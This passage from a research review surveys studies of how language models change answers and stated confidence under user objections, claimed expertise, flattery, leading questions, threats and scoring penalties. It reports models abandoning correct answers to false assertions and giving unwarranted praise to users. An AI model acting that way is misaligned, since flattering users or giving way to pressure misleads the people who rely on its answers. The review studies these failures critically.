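In the plain version, asking for confidence hardly affected GPT-4o mini on the two factual sets, while Mistral 7B became much more resistant on general knowledge, with its score rising from 8.9 to 45.2. GPT-4o mini's big losses on the factual sets came with certain added tactics. For example, when the system prompt described the model as prone to confirmation bias, its general knowledge score was 49 points lower with the confidence request than without it. Stating confidence makes some models give way more under some prompts, but this is not a general rule.

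Huang and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Stating confidence may bring out hidden uncertainty. This fits their observation that when a model changed its answer, its stated confidence had started at about 4.2 and fallen each round, but it does not explain why Mistral improved. The extra task may also make it harder for a model to keep its answer, but then the smallest models should have been harmed most, and they mostly improved. Finally, stated confidence may be only weakly connected to whatever keeps an answer stable, which would explain why stating it did not help, but not why it did harm.

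The request for confidence might also have changed how models interpreted the question. That seems a likelier explanation than a loss of confidence for Qwen2.5 7B's collapse on hateful posts, where answers are partly a matter of opinion. Asking instead for an unrelated number, such as the question's word count, would show whether the effect came from asking for confidence specifically.

The choice of questions may have favoured GPT-4o mini, because the researchers kept only those that GPT-4o, a closely related model, had answered with at least 95% token probability. They also did not compute calibration, so the drop in confidence before a change of answer may have matched the model's real chance of being right or may just have been a reaction to being contradicted.

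If, as this result suggests, asking for confidence changes how often a model abandons its answer, other pressure experiments that ask for it before the objection partly cause the behaviour they measure. Researchers could measure the size of this effect with a control group of conversations that have no confidence question.

### Whether pressure changes the estimate or only the report

When a model drops an answer after a user objects, its confidence in that answer may have fallen, or only what it writes may have changed. DuET-PD and PARROT cannot distinguish between these cases. The probability of a letter on a multiple-choice question is the probability that the model will *write* that letter, so the probability of the new answer's letter would rise in either case.

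Tran's study is more useful here because it applied several measures to the same conversations. The table shows the average change in each measure between Qwen2.5 7B's first and second answers to 200 trivia questions. The model answered 59.5% of the questions correctly the first time.

| User's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
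| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Agrees and asks again | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence fell and likelihood rose after every message, so they cannot both track the same estimate. Tran argues that likelihood rises because models readily repeat text already in the conversation. Stated confidence fell even when the user supplied the right answer and accuracy rose by 25 points. That would make sense if, as Kumaran argues, stated confidence reflects readiness to commit to an answer more than the evidence for it.

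When the user named a wrong answer, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 30 questions. On these, P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer, fell by 0.845 on average, so it averaged at most 0.155 after the switch. On average, then, the model rated its new answers as very probably false. It seems to have changed the answer it reported while keeping much of its original estimate of which answer was right.

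P(True) also still separated right answers from wrong ones well after the objection, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.85 before. The AUROC of likelihood fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73. Stated confidence therefore became a better guide to which answers were wrong, although it also became far too low overall.

This evidence comes from one small model, and asking whether an answer is true may itself prompt the model to re-evaluate it. The evidence also conflicts with results from Zhang and colleagues, who found that P(True) can become less calibrated under pressure. In their test of the same model on the same trivia dataset, the ECE of P(True) rose from 0.314 to 0.383 after an objection. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.229 to 0.325.

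Examining the model's internals has not settled the question. Tran trained a simple classifier to predict from Qwen2.5 7B's internal activity whether its first answers were right, then applied it unchanged to the second answers. The classifier's score rose when the model kept a wrong answer, which suggests that the classifier was partly detecting whether the model had stuck with its answer. This pattern did not hold on new questions in most of the other models tested.

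### Results on frontier models

Most of the models in these studies are small, old or both. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested three models much closer to the frontier, along with Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 200 hard reasoning and maths questions and then received either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" in separate conversations. The table shows how many answers were right.

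| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 gave up 72 right answers after the mild question and 30 after the flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 9 after the mild question and 93 after the contradiction. A test that used only one of these messages would therefore have ranked the models in the wrong order for the other message.

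Saadat and Nemzer asked the models to state their confidence from 1 to 100 in a third conversation, where nobody had challenged the answer, so the study does not show how a challenge affected it. To stay calibrated, GPT-5.2 would have had to lower its average stated confidence to about 34% after "Are you sure?", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 25% after "You are wrong!"

Their confidence score is also a poor measure of calibration. It adds the stated figure for each right answer and subtracts it for each wrong one, so a model that is more likely right than wrong does best by always stating 100. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13,795. With 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time. Its score is what one would expect from an accurate model that is almost always certain.

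In PARROT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up only about 7% of its right answers, compared with 71% after "You are wrong!" GPT-5 gave up 10 out of about 1,200 there. PARROT used easier questions, and its false claim named a specific option and came in the same message as the question, before the model had answered. Any of these differences could explain the gap between Claude's two results.

Studies of newer models have tested stated confidence or social pressure, but not both together. Shapira and colleagues counted how often Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a user's suggestion, but did not measure the models' confidence. *ConfidenceBench* scored stated confidence without any pushback and found that recent models are not necessarily well calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst Brier score of the 15 models, 0.367. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports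 that GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence of 90% or more for almost all its answers, while Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range. If GPT-5.6 Sol remained this confident after a user objected, every correct answer it abandoned would become a confident error.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine technical reports from model developers and found no calibration figures in them, even for answers that users had not challenged.

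## Claimed authority and flattery

Most of the objections described so far came from users who gave the model no reason to trust them. Real users often give one, such as "I've been a nurse for twenty years". They may also praise the model or show which answer they hope for. A claim of expertise is useful evidence if it is true, but a model usually can't check it. Praise and hopes provide almost no evidence about which answer is correct.

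### What a claim of expertise should do

Suppose half of the users who claim expertise have it, and that on two-option questions the real experts are right 90% of the time and the others 50%. A user who claims expertise is then right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the time, like the adviser in the earlier example, so a contradiction should again lower a model's confidence from 0.8 to about 0.63. If the model treated the claim as certainly true, its confidence would fall to 0.31 and it would switch its answer.

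| Confidence before | After a contradiction, claim discounted | After a contradiction, claim fully believed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Discounting unverified expertise changes the answer only when the model's confidence is between 0.7 and 0.9. Below 0.7 the model should switch with or without the discount, and above 0.9 it should keep its answer even if a real expert disagrees.

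A contradiction is also evidence about whether the user is an expert. Real experts would dispute only 26% of the answers that this model gives at 0.8 confidence, while the others would dispute 50%. After one contradiction, the chance that the user is an expert falls from 50% to about 34%, so the user's objection to a different answer should count for less. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes two Bayesian models of testimony in which an implausible statement likewise lowers the probability that the speaker is reliable. Expertise is only part of credibility. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* separates it from trustworthiness, meaning the intention to give accurate information. A doctor who wants to win an argument may have expertise but not intend to give accurate information.

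Models seem to discount hearsay a little when they state probabilities. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a conclusion was, then added a sentence that made it more or less likely, introduced either as something "you learned" or with "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings, with models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On average, the new sentences moved the stated probability 16 to 29 points in the right direction, and in 13 of the 15 combinations hearsay moved it 2 to 9 points less. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so it can't show whether this discount is the right size. Hearsay also made several models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which a simple discount would not do.

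### The same answer without a speaker

A message such as "As a doctor, I think it's B" contains both a speaker and an answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested the effect of removing the speaker. Six small open models answered multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, read some added text, and answered again. In the main conditions, the added text was six lines giving the same wrong answer, and only their supposed source changed. The table gives the share of right answers that the models abandoned.

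| Text before the second answer | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read the question carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines naming a wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same lines from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Named people giving the wrong answer in conversational sentences | 66.8% |
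| A panel of expert professors giving the wrong answer | 79.4% |

The effect came mainly from the assertion that a particular answer was correct. Extra text alone had a much smaller effect, as the neutral reminders show, and the nonexistent option shows that repeating something that looks like an answer is not enough either. Rewording each of the six lines hardly changed the result (65.9%), and pushing a random wrong option instead of the one the model found most plausible lowered it only to 60.7%.

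The expert panel added 12.9 points to this effect, but little of that came from the word "expert". On questions where models started with less than 0.9 confidence, labelling each line "Expert" added 1.9 points, and introducing the speakers as a panel of professors added another 8.8. Non-human sources also swayed models, which abandoned 80.4% of their right answers when the wrong one appeared in a retrieved reference and 67.7% when it appeared in a corrupted log.

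A repeated sentence also persuaded models more than agreement among different speakers did, although six independent people who agree provide much more evidence than one sentence printed six times. In a test with two of the models, six lines of repeated text overturned 74.7% of right answers, while six lines from different speakers overturned 62.7%. A single line with no speaker overturned 91.6%, while a single line from a named speaker overturned 51.3%.

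These results weaken earlier claims that models conform to groups or defer to authority. Models gave way to the expert panel 79.4% of the time, but they also gave way 66.5% of the time when there were no experts, so a study that used only the panel would have overstated the experts' influence. PARROT has the same limitation because it had no version without an expert. The comparison with people who shift their views towards a known audience is also weaker, since most of the effect in models occurs without an audience.

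Persuasion probably accounts for only part of the 66.5%. When the six lines gave the *right* answer with no speaker, models still abandoned 25.7% of their right answers, more than twice as many as after a request to double-check. The added text seems to have disrupted them whatever it said. Hu and Qu also hid the answer options in one test. The wrong answer then overturned 75.4% of right answers, but asking again overturned about 49%, and the expert panel added only 2.1 points. Even when the text named no speaker, it arrived in the conversation as input, so a model could have assumed that the user endorsed it.

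The models were about as confident in their new wrong answers as they had been in the right ones they gave up. The average token probability of the chosen option was 0.90 before the change and 0.92 after. The prompt also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, but Hu and Qu did not analyse those ratings.

Stated confidence can behave similarly. In an exploratory analysis in *The Civilization Framework* (2026), models with restricted means of checking their answers stated an average confidence of 45.5% and were right 32.5% of the time. When a wrong answer came first, stated confidence rose to 69.2% but accuracy only to 34.0%, so overconfidence grew from 13 to 35 percentage points.

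### How much the speaker's rank matters

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) varied the seniority of the person endorsing an answer. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in maths, law and medicine, each followed by one line saying that, for example, a first-year medical student thought the answer was B. The table shows how wrong endorsements affected a small DeepSeek reasoning model on medical exam questions. Without any endorsement, the model answered 54.3% of them correctly. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability across the options, so lower entropy means higher confidence.

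| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 | +0.131 |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 | +0.110 |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 | −0.261 |

The students' wrong answers made the model slightly less confident, which was appropriate because it had also become slightly less accurate. After the physician's wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 18.7%, but its confidence rose.

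Giving more weight to a physician than to a student is sensible, though Mammen and colleagues call this pattern authority bias. A model that gets 54% of medical questions right should usually follow a physician who gets 90% right. The danger is that anyone can type "board-certified physician", and this model appears to have given the unverified title full or nearly full weight.

Some other results suggest that the added line had effects unrelated to who was speaking. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on algebra questions rose by 18.5 points after a high school student endorsed a wrong answer. Mammen and colleagues did not test a version without a speaker, which might have helped explain this. They also read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so the reasoning models could not work through the questions.

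### Yielding when certain and when uncertain

A model should yield to a suggestion more easily when it is unsure, because it then has less reason to keep its own answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tested whether models do this. They measured certainty by asking each ten-option question 50 or 100 times and recording how often the answers agreed. They counted a model as certain only if it gave the same answer every time.

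They then asked the question again with four options, the correct answer and three random wrong ones. Once the model had chosen, they offered it a new option, which was always wrong, and asked whether it would switch. The table shows how often models switched.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain | Seven-model average, certain | Seven-model average, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
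| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

GPT-5.4 was four times as likely to switch its answer to economics questions when uncertain as when certain, but certainty made almost no difference to how often it switched diagnoses. Llama 3.3 70B showed the largest difference on economics questions, switching 7.0% of the time when certain and 77.2% when uncertain.

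Guo and colleagues call switching under certainty "pure sycophancy", but the figures in the table come from a neutral prompt that only asked the model to consider another option, without claiming that the option was right.

Some of the switching may also have been reasonable given the model's earlier answers. If the answer it always gave to the ten-option question was wrong, there was a 5 in 9 chance that this answer was missing from the later test, in which case the model's first choice there was a fallback. There was a 1 in 9 chance that this answer was the new option, in which case the model would have been switching back to its original answer. Both problems would be most common on hard questions, where models are more often consistently wrong.

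Guo and colleagues also varied the source of the new option, attributing it to the user, or to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists who had "just reviewed this question". Models generally switched more often when the source was more authoritative, though Guo and colleagues show this only as fitted curves. On economics questions, the expert panel made Mistral and Qwen2.5 more likely to switch even when they were certain. For GPT-5.4, the panel changed only how steeply switching rose with uncertainty. This is closer to what Bayes' rule requires, since an expert's opinion should change a model's answer only when the model's confidence is lower than the expert's reliability.

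The study shows that uncertainty measured from repeated answers helps predict when a model will give way. Models were not asked to state their confidence, so the study does not show whether they would have warned the user that they were unsure.

### Comparing tactics

Two studies of recent models compared claimed authority with other kinds of pressure. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 200 questions with reasoning mode off. A scripted user then pushed a particular answer for three turns. The wording of the push was always the same, but in 12 of the 13 conditions an extra sentence came before it. In one, the user claimed to have formally studied the area for twenty years.

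The extra sentences made little difference. Models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations with no extra sentence, 15.9% when the user claimed expertise and 17.4% when the user said that everyone else agreed. Some tactics lowered the rate, which fell to 9.1% when the model was told that it must either agree or not care about the user.

The type of question mattered far more. Models gave in to the user on simple facts in 1.3% of conversations but endorsed the user's preference on personal choices in 77.0%. For each logic puzzle, Yang and colleagues used a solver to find the smallest number of clues that together ruled out the user's wrong answer. Models adopted that answer 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough to rule it out and 48.0% of the time when it took 12 or 16.

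They also separated puzzles that a model could usually solve from those it usually couldn't. On the harder type of puzzle, models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could usually solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually couldn't. This is better evidence that models rarely abandon what they know than Guo and colleagues' measure of consistency, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. When Yang and colleagues set reasoning to maximum for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, neither model adopted a wrong answer on any puzzle or system of equations.

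Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, found much larger differences between tactics. They tested five models on questions about images, such as clock faces and pathology slides, and kept only the questions each model answered correctly without pressure. The table shows the average rate at which the five models adopted the user's wrong answer.

| What the user did | In the same message as the question | After the model had answered |
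|---|---|---|
| Stated the wrong answer plainly | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Claimed authority | 45.1% | 34.8% |
| Said that others agreed | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Said they believed it | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| Expressed strong confidence | 24.0% | 23.8% |

The plain statement was the most effective in both settings. Claimed authority came second when it was included with the question, but was less effective than social consensus once the model had answered. Yang and colleagues, who also had users speak after the first answer, likewise found consensus slightly more effective than authority.

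The studies disagree about how much the tactic matters, and their designs may explain why. Yang and colleagues added each tactic to the same assertion. Islam and colleagues used a different message for each tactic, so some versions may have asserted the wrong answer less directly. When they tried three more wordings of each tactic, plain statements and claimed authority still ranked highest, but the order of the weaker tactics was less certain. Answers to questions about images may also be harder for a model to check, which would make any tactic more likely to work.

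Neither study found a user's claim of expertise much more persuasive than a plain assertion. Expert panels and physicians were much more persuasive in other experiments, but those prompts presented the experts' opinions as fact, whereas users in these two studies vouched for themselves. Current models may therefore partly discount users' claims of expertise. Testing this directly would require varying both who makes the claim and whether the model can verify it.

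### Praise and requests for approval

"Flattery" could mean praise for the model, such as "You're brilliant at this", which is no reason for it to change its confidence. Praise for a particular *answer* can be a reason, because a user who knows the subject is confirming that the answer is right.

A limited literature search found no study of how praising a model affects its stated confidence. The closest result is Tran's finding that Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell when the user asked again, and that agreeing with its answer made no difference to the size of the drop. Yang and colleagues' study included users who said they felt joyful but did not praise the model. These users got the model to accept their answer in 12.8% of conversations, slightly less often than users who only repeated their answer.

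Researchers studying praise have instead looked at how models flatter users. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found unwarranted praise in 53.9% of GPT-5.4's responses to users' moral reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave such praise in 41.9% of its responses about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% of those about economics and 0.3% of those about chemistry.

Asking for approval is a different kind of pressure because it tells the model what the user wants to hear. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models on the same situations with and without a social cue, such as a request for validation or an expression of distress. The situations included requests for personal advice and disputes in which a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Requests for validation and expressions of distress often made models more likely to side with the user. An instruction to judge independently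 tended to reduce this likelihood.

Yang and colleagues found that distress added nothing when the user was already pushing an answer, with models giving way in 14.9% of conversations when the user felt hopeless. *SyPS* instead compared emotional appeals with a neutral request. An emotional appeal may work mostly by revealing which answer the user wants, in which case it would add little once the user has said so. Both studies recorded whether models agreed with the user, not how confident they were.

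### Leading questions

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. Some questions were neutral, and others were statements ending in "right?" or "maybe?". Parikh asked about both options for each decision, in separate conversations, so that a model's own preference would cancel out. The table shows how often models said yes.

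| Neutral question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same question after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Models agreed more with the hesitant version than with the confident one under every wording. This isn't necessarily deference, because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" could mean only that Luna *might* be better, which is easy to accept.

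With the first wording, newer models resisted "right?" more than older ones. Compared with the neutral question, adding "right?" made GPT-3.5 Turbo 4 points more likely to agree and GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less likely. For Anthropic's models, the effect went from +7 points with Claude 3 Haiku to −39 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. This trend disappeared when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", because adding "right?" then made almost every generation less likely to agree.

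The newer models still responded to users' preferences. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement was 24 points higher on average than with the neutral question, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Their resistance seems to depend on how the question is phrased, even though both versions reveal the same preference.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, found that more certain users usually got *more* agreement, especially when they phrased their view as a command. They nudged six models towards an answer and then away from it, and compared how often the models gave that answer:

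$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{nudge towards it}) + \tau}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{nudge away from it}) + \tau}$$

Here τ is one millionth, which prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the nudge made no difference. On personal disputes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 and Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which means that Mistral gave an answer roughly three times as often when nudged towards it. Very high scores are misleading because a model that never gives the answer after the opposite nudge can score close to 6.

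Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes moved the other way. On debate questions, its score was −0.969 when the user asked a leading question very confidently, so it was about nine times as likely to say yes when nudged towards no. This fits Parikh's finding that newer models resist confident tag questions. Sounding sure therefore has no consistent effect, and a test with only one phrasing could show either deference or resistance in the same model.

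In Parikh's study, models said yes about 72% of the time after statements like "I've settled on Luna", averaged over both options. Only one of the two options can be the better choice, so yes could be right in at most 50% of cases, or 69% of the times models said it. A model that attached 90% confidence to each yes would be overconfident by at least about 21 points. This calculation is hypothetical because the questions had no correct answers and the models stated no confidence.

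## Threats, rewards and announced penalties

Some users try to get better answers by threatening a model or offering it money. Others announce how they will score the answer, such as by deducting four points for a mistake. These messages contain no information about the question, so they should not change the probability that a given answer is right. A scoring rule should still change the model's behaviour, because it determines how sure the model needs to be before answering is worth the risk.

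### When it pays to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has probability *c* of being right, its expected score is

$$c \times 1 + (1 - c) \times (-L) = c(1 + L) - L.$$

Answering beats abstaining only when this is above zero, which means

$$c > \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

When the penalty *L* is 4, a model should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. At exactly 80%, it would on average gain four points from four right answers and lose four on the fifth, which would be wrong. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for 10 and about 99% for 100.

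Some scoring rules also give points for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the general threshold, where *R* is the number of points for each outcome:

$$p^* = \frac{R_{\text{abstain}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}{R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}$$

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed putting such rules into the prompts of standard benchmarks. The prompt would state a threshold *t* and the matching penalty, *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, which the paper misprints as 2.

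*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a rule of this kind gives a model an incentive but no information about how likely it is to be right. A model might be 90% confident in every answer but right only 60% of the time. With a penalty of 4, it would answer everything, as the rule recommends at 90% confidence, and lose an average of 1 point per question. Another model might have accurate confidence but answer even when the rule recommends abstaining. Both would score badly, and distinguishing them requires an experiment that records confidence as well as decisions.

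### Threats and tips

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said models tend to do better when people threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* by adding one of eight messages to difficult multiple-choice questions and comparing the results with those from a plain prompt. Some messages were threats, such as "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" Others offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, or said the answer mattered for the user's career. One was a forwarded email saying the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials.

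The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, and the Flash versions of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. Each answered 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions 25 times with every prompt. Of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each set, 5 were statistically significant for science and 10 for engineering, nearly all involving the two Gemini models. The Gemini models scored lower on the engineering questions with the email prompt because they sometimes discussed the email instead of answering. The only notable gain was almost 10 points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash with a prompt in which it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment.

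Accuracy on single questions changed much more, rising by up to 36 points on some and falling by up to 35 on others. Meincke and colleagues conclude that these effects are real but unpredictable, but many of them could be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 trials has a standard error of about 14 points. With hundreds of questions and eight messages, chance alone should produce some differences of 35 points.

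The Wharton test measured accuracy, not confidence, so it would not detect a threat that left accuracy unchanged but raised a model's stated confidence from 80% to 95%. No published study appears to have measured stated confidence under an explicit threat. The closest is an experiment on insults by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They placed short remarks before the questions in eight classification tasks and asked three open 7-to-8-billion-parameter models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10.

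| Remark before the questions | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Insult or criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |

Insults such as "You don't know anything about logic" made the models slightly more confident. A remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster did the same, so the hostility itself probably had little effect on average confidence. Praise raised stated confidence the most. All three kinds of remark weakened the link between stated confidence and token probabilities. The researchers did not report calibration for these prompts, so it is unclear how much the changes reduced the accuracy of the stated figures.

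Models can decline unanswerable questions much more often when a prompt combines emotional or personal stakes with a push to abstain. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered images and documents so that some questions about them had no answer. GPT-5 declined 4.9% of the unanswerable image questions with an ordinary prompt and 37.2% with a prompt that pressed it to abstain and spelled out consequences for wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 1.2% to 41.7%. Because the pressure and the consequences were added together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

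Madhusudhan and colleagues also asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and counted ratings of 3 or below as abstentions. By this measure, GPT-5 abstained on 39.0% of the unanswerable image questions under the ordinary prompt and 42.3% under the added pressure. Even under the ordinary prompt, it gave low ratings to many questions that it still answered. The pressure had a larger effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, raising its rate from 26.6% to 56.7%.

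### Penalties that change neither confidence nor decisions

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, measured models' stated confidence and abstention while varying the penalty for wrong answers. They gave ten models school maths problems, graduate-level science questions, and very hard expert questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the trial. Raising the penalty across that range should have raised the confidence the models required before answering from 9% to 99%.

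Stated confidence hardly changed. This is the right result, because the score depended only on the answer, so a model could not improve it by overstating or understating its confidence. Announced scoring did change the figures models gave in the urn game described earlier, where the score depended on the figure itself.

Abstention rates also hardly changed, and the models still answered almost every question. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divided the average points per question by 1 + *L* to make scores comparable across penalties. A model that always abstained would score 0.

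| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched its confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

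GPT-5 nano stated about 51% confidence on average but kept answering when it needed at least 91%. For the last column, the researchers ignored each model's own decision about whether to answer and withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. This improved the scores of all ten models.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. On these questions, that overstates how well the models knew their own uncertainty. Their stated confidence was far too high, with a calibration error between 0.47 and 0.85. Even with the threshold applied, all ten scored below 0, so they would have done better to abstain every time. When most answers are wrong and mistakes are heavily penalized, almost any rule that makes a model answer less will raise its score. The science questions are better evidence, because most models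 were much better calibrated on them. There, averaged over all penalties, the threshold raised GPT-5 mini's score from 0.25 to 0.32.

Both versions of the prompt offered the option to abstain but then included the instruction "provide your best answer", which may also have encouraged the model to answer.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found the same lack of response in 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, before they used penalties in training. When told they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time loses about 9 points per question on average.

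Accuracy stayed mostly flat as well, but this part of the study did not measure stated confidence, so it cannot show whether the models answered despite being unsure or were sure of their answers. If a model were 99.5% sure of every answer, it would be rational given that confidence to keep answering at a penalty of 100, and the problem would be its calibration.

### Prompts that do change how often models abstain

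Announced points had more effect in an experiment by Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*. Their prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, takes 1 away for a wrong one and gives 0.4 for abstaining, so the threshold is (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 70%. It also asks for a stated confidence and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. When a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess and its confidence in that guess. They then removed each part of the prompt in turn. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on trivia questions, many of them about obscure subjects:

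| Prompt | Questions answered | Errors among those answers | ECE, including best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.10 |
| Without the points | 76% | 43% | 0.17 |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.12 |
| Without the confidence request | 25% | 26% | not available |

Announcing the point values raised abstention from 24% to 44% and improved calibration. Stated confidence probably changed too, because the overall error rate, counting best guesses, changed only modestly as the researchers added to the prompt. Confidence also matched decisions to answer or abstain fairly well. When GPT-5 mini gave a correct answer, its confidence was mostly 0.8 or higher. The guesses it had first withheld were mostly wrong, and its confidence in them was often between 0.1 and 0.4.

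Some of this agreement may come from the order of the questions. The model rated its confidence in a withheld guess only after it had declined to answer, and a high rating would have contradicted that decision. Asking for confidence before offering the option to abstain would avoid this problem.

The models also did not use the points to calculate when to answer. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 while keeping the reward for abstaining at 0.4 raises the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to 99.4%, yet GPT-5 mini responded far more to the size of the reward for abstaining than to that of the penalty. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the principles improved the choice of which answers to withhold more than the reward for abstaining did.

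*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effects of wording and incentives, which are easy to confuse in such experiments. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt instructed the models to abstain below a threshold *t* and awarded *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half the prompts also told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

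| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, even with no scoring rule. The models abstained slightly less often when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, though a higher threshold should have made them abstain more. Without the extra line, they also declined up to 40% of the questions, depending on the model, at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same.

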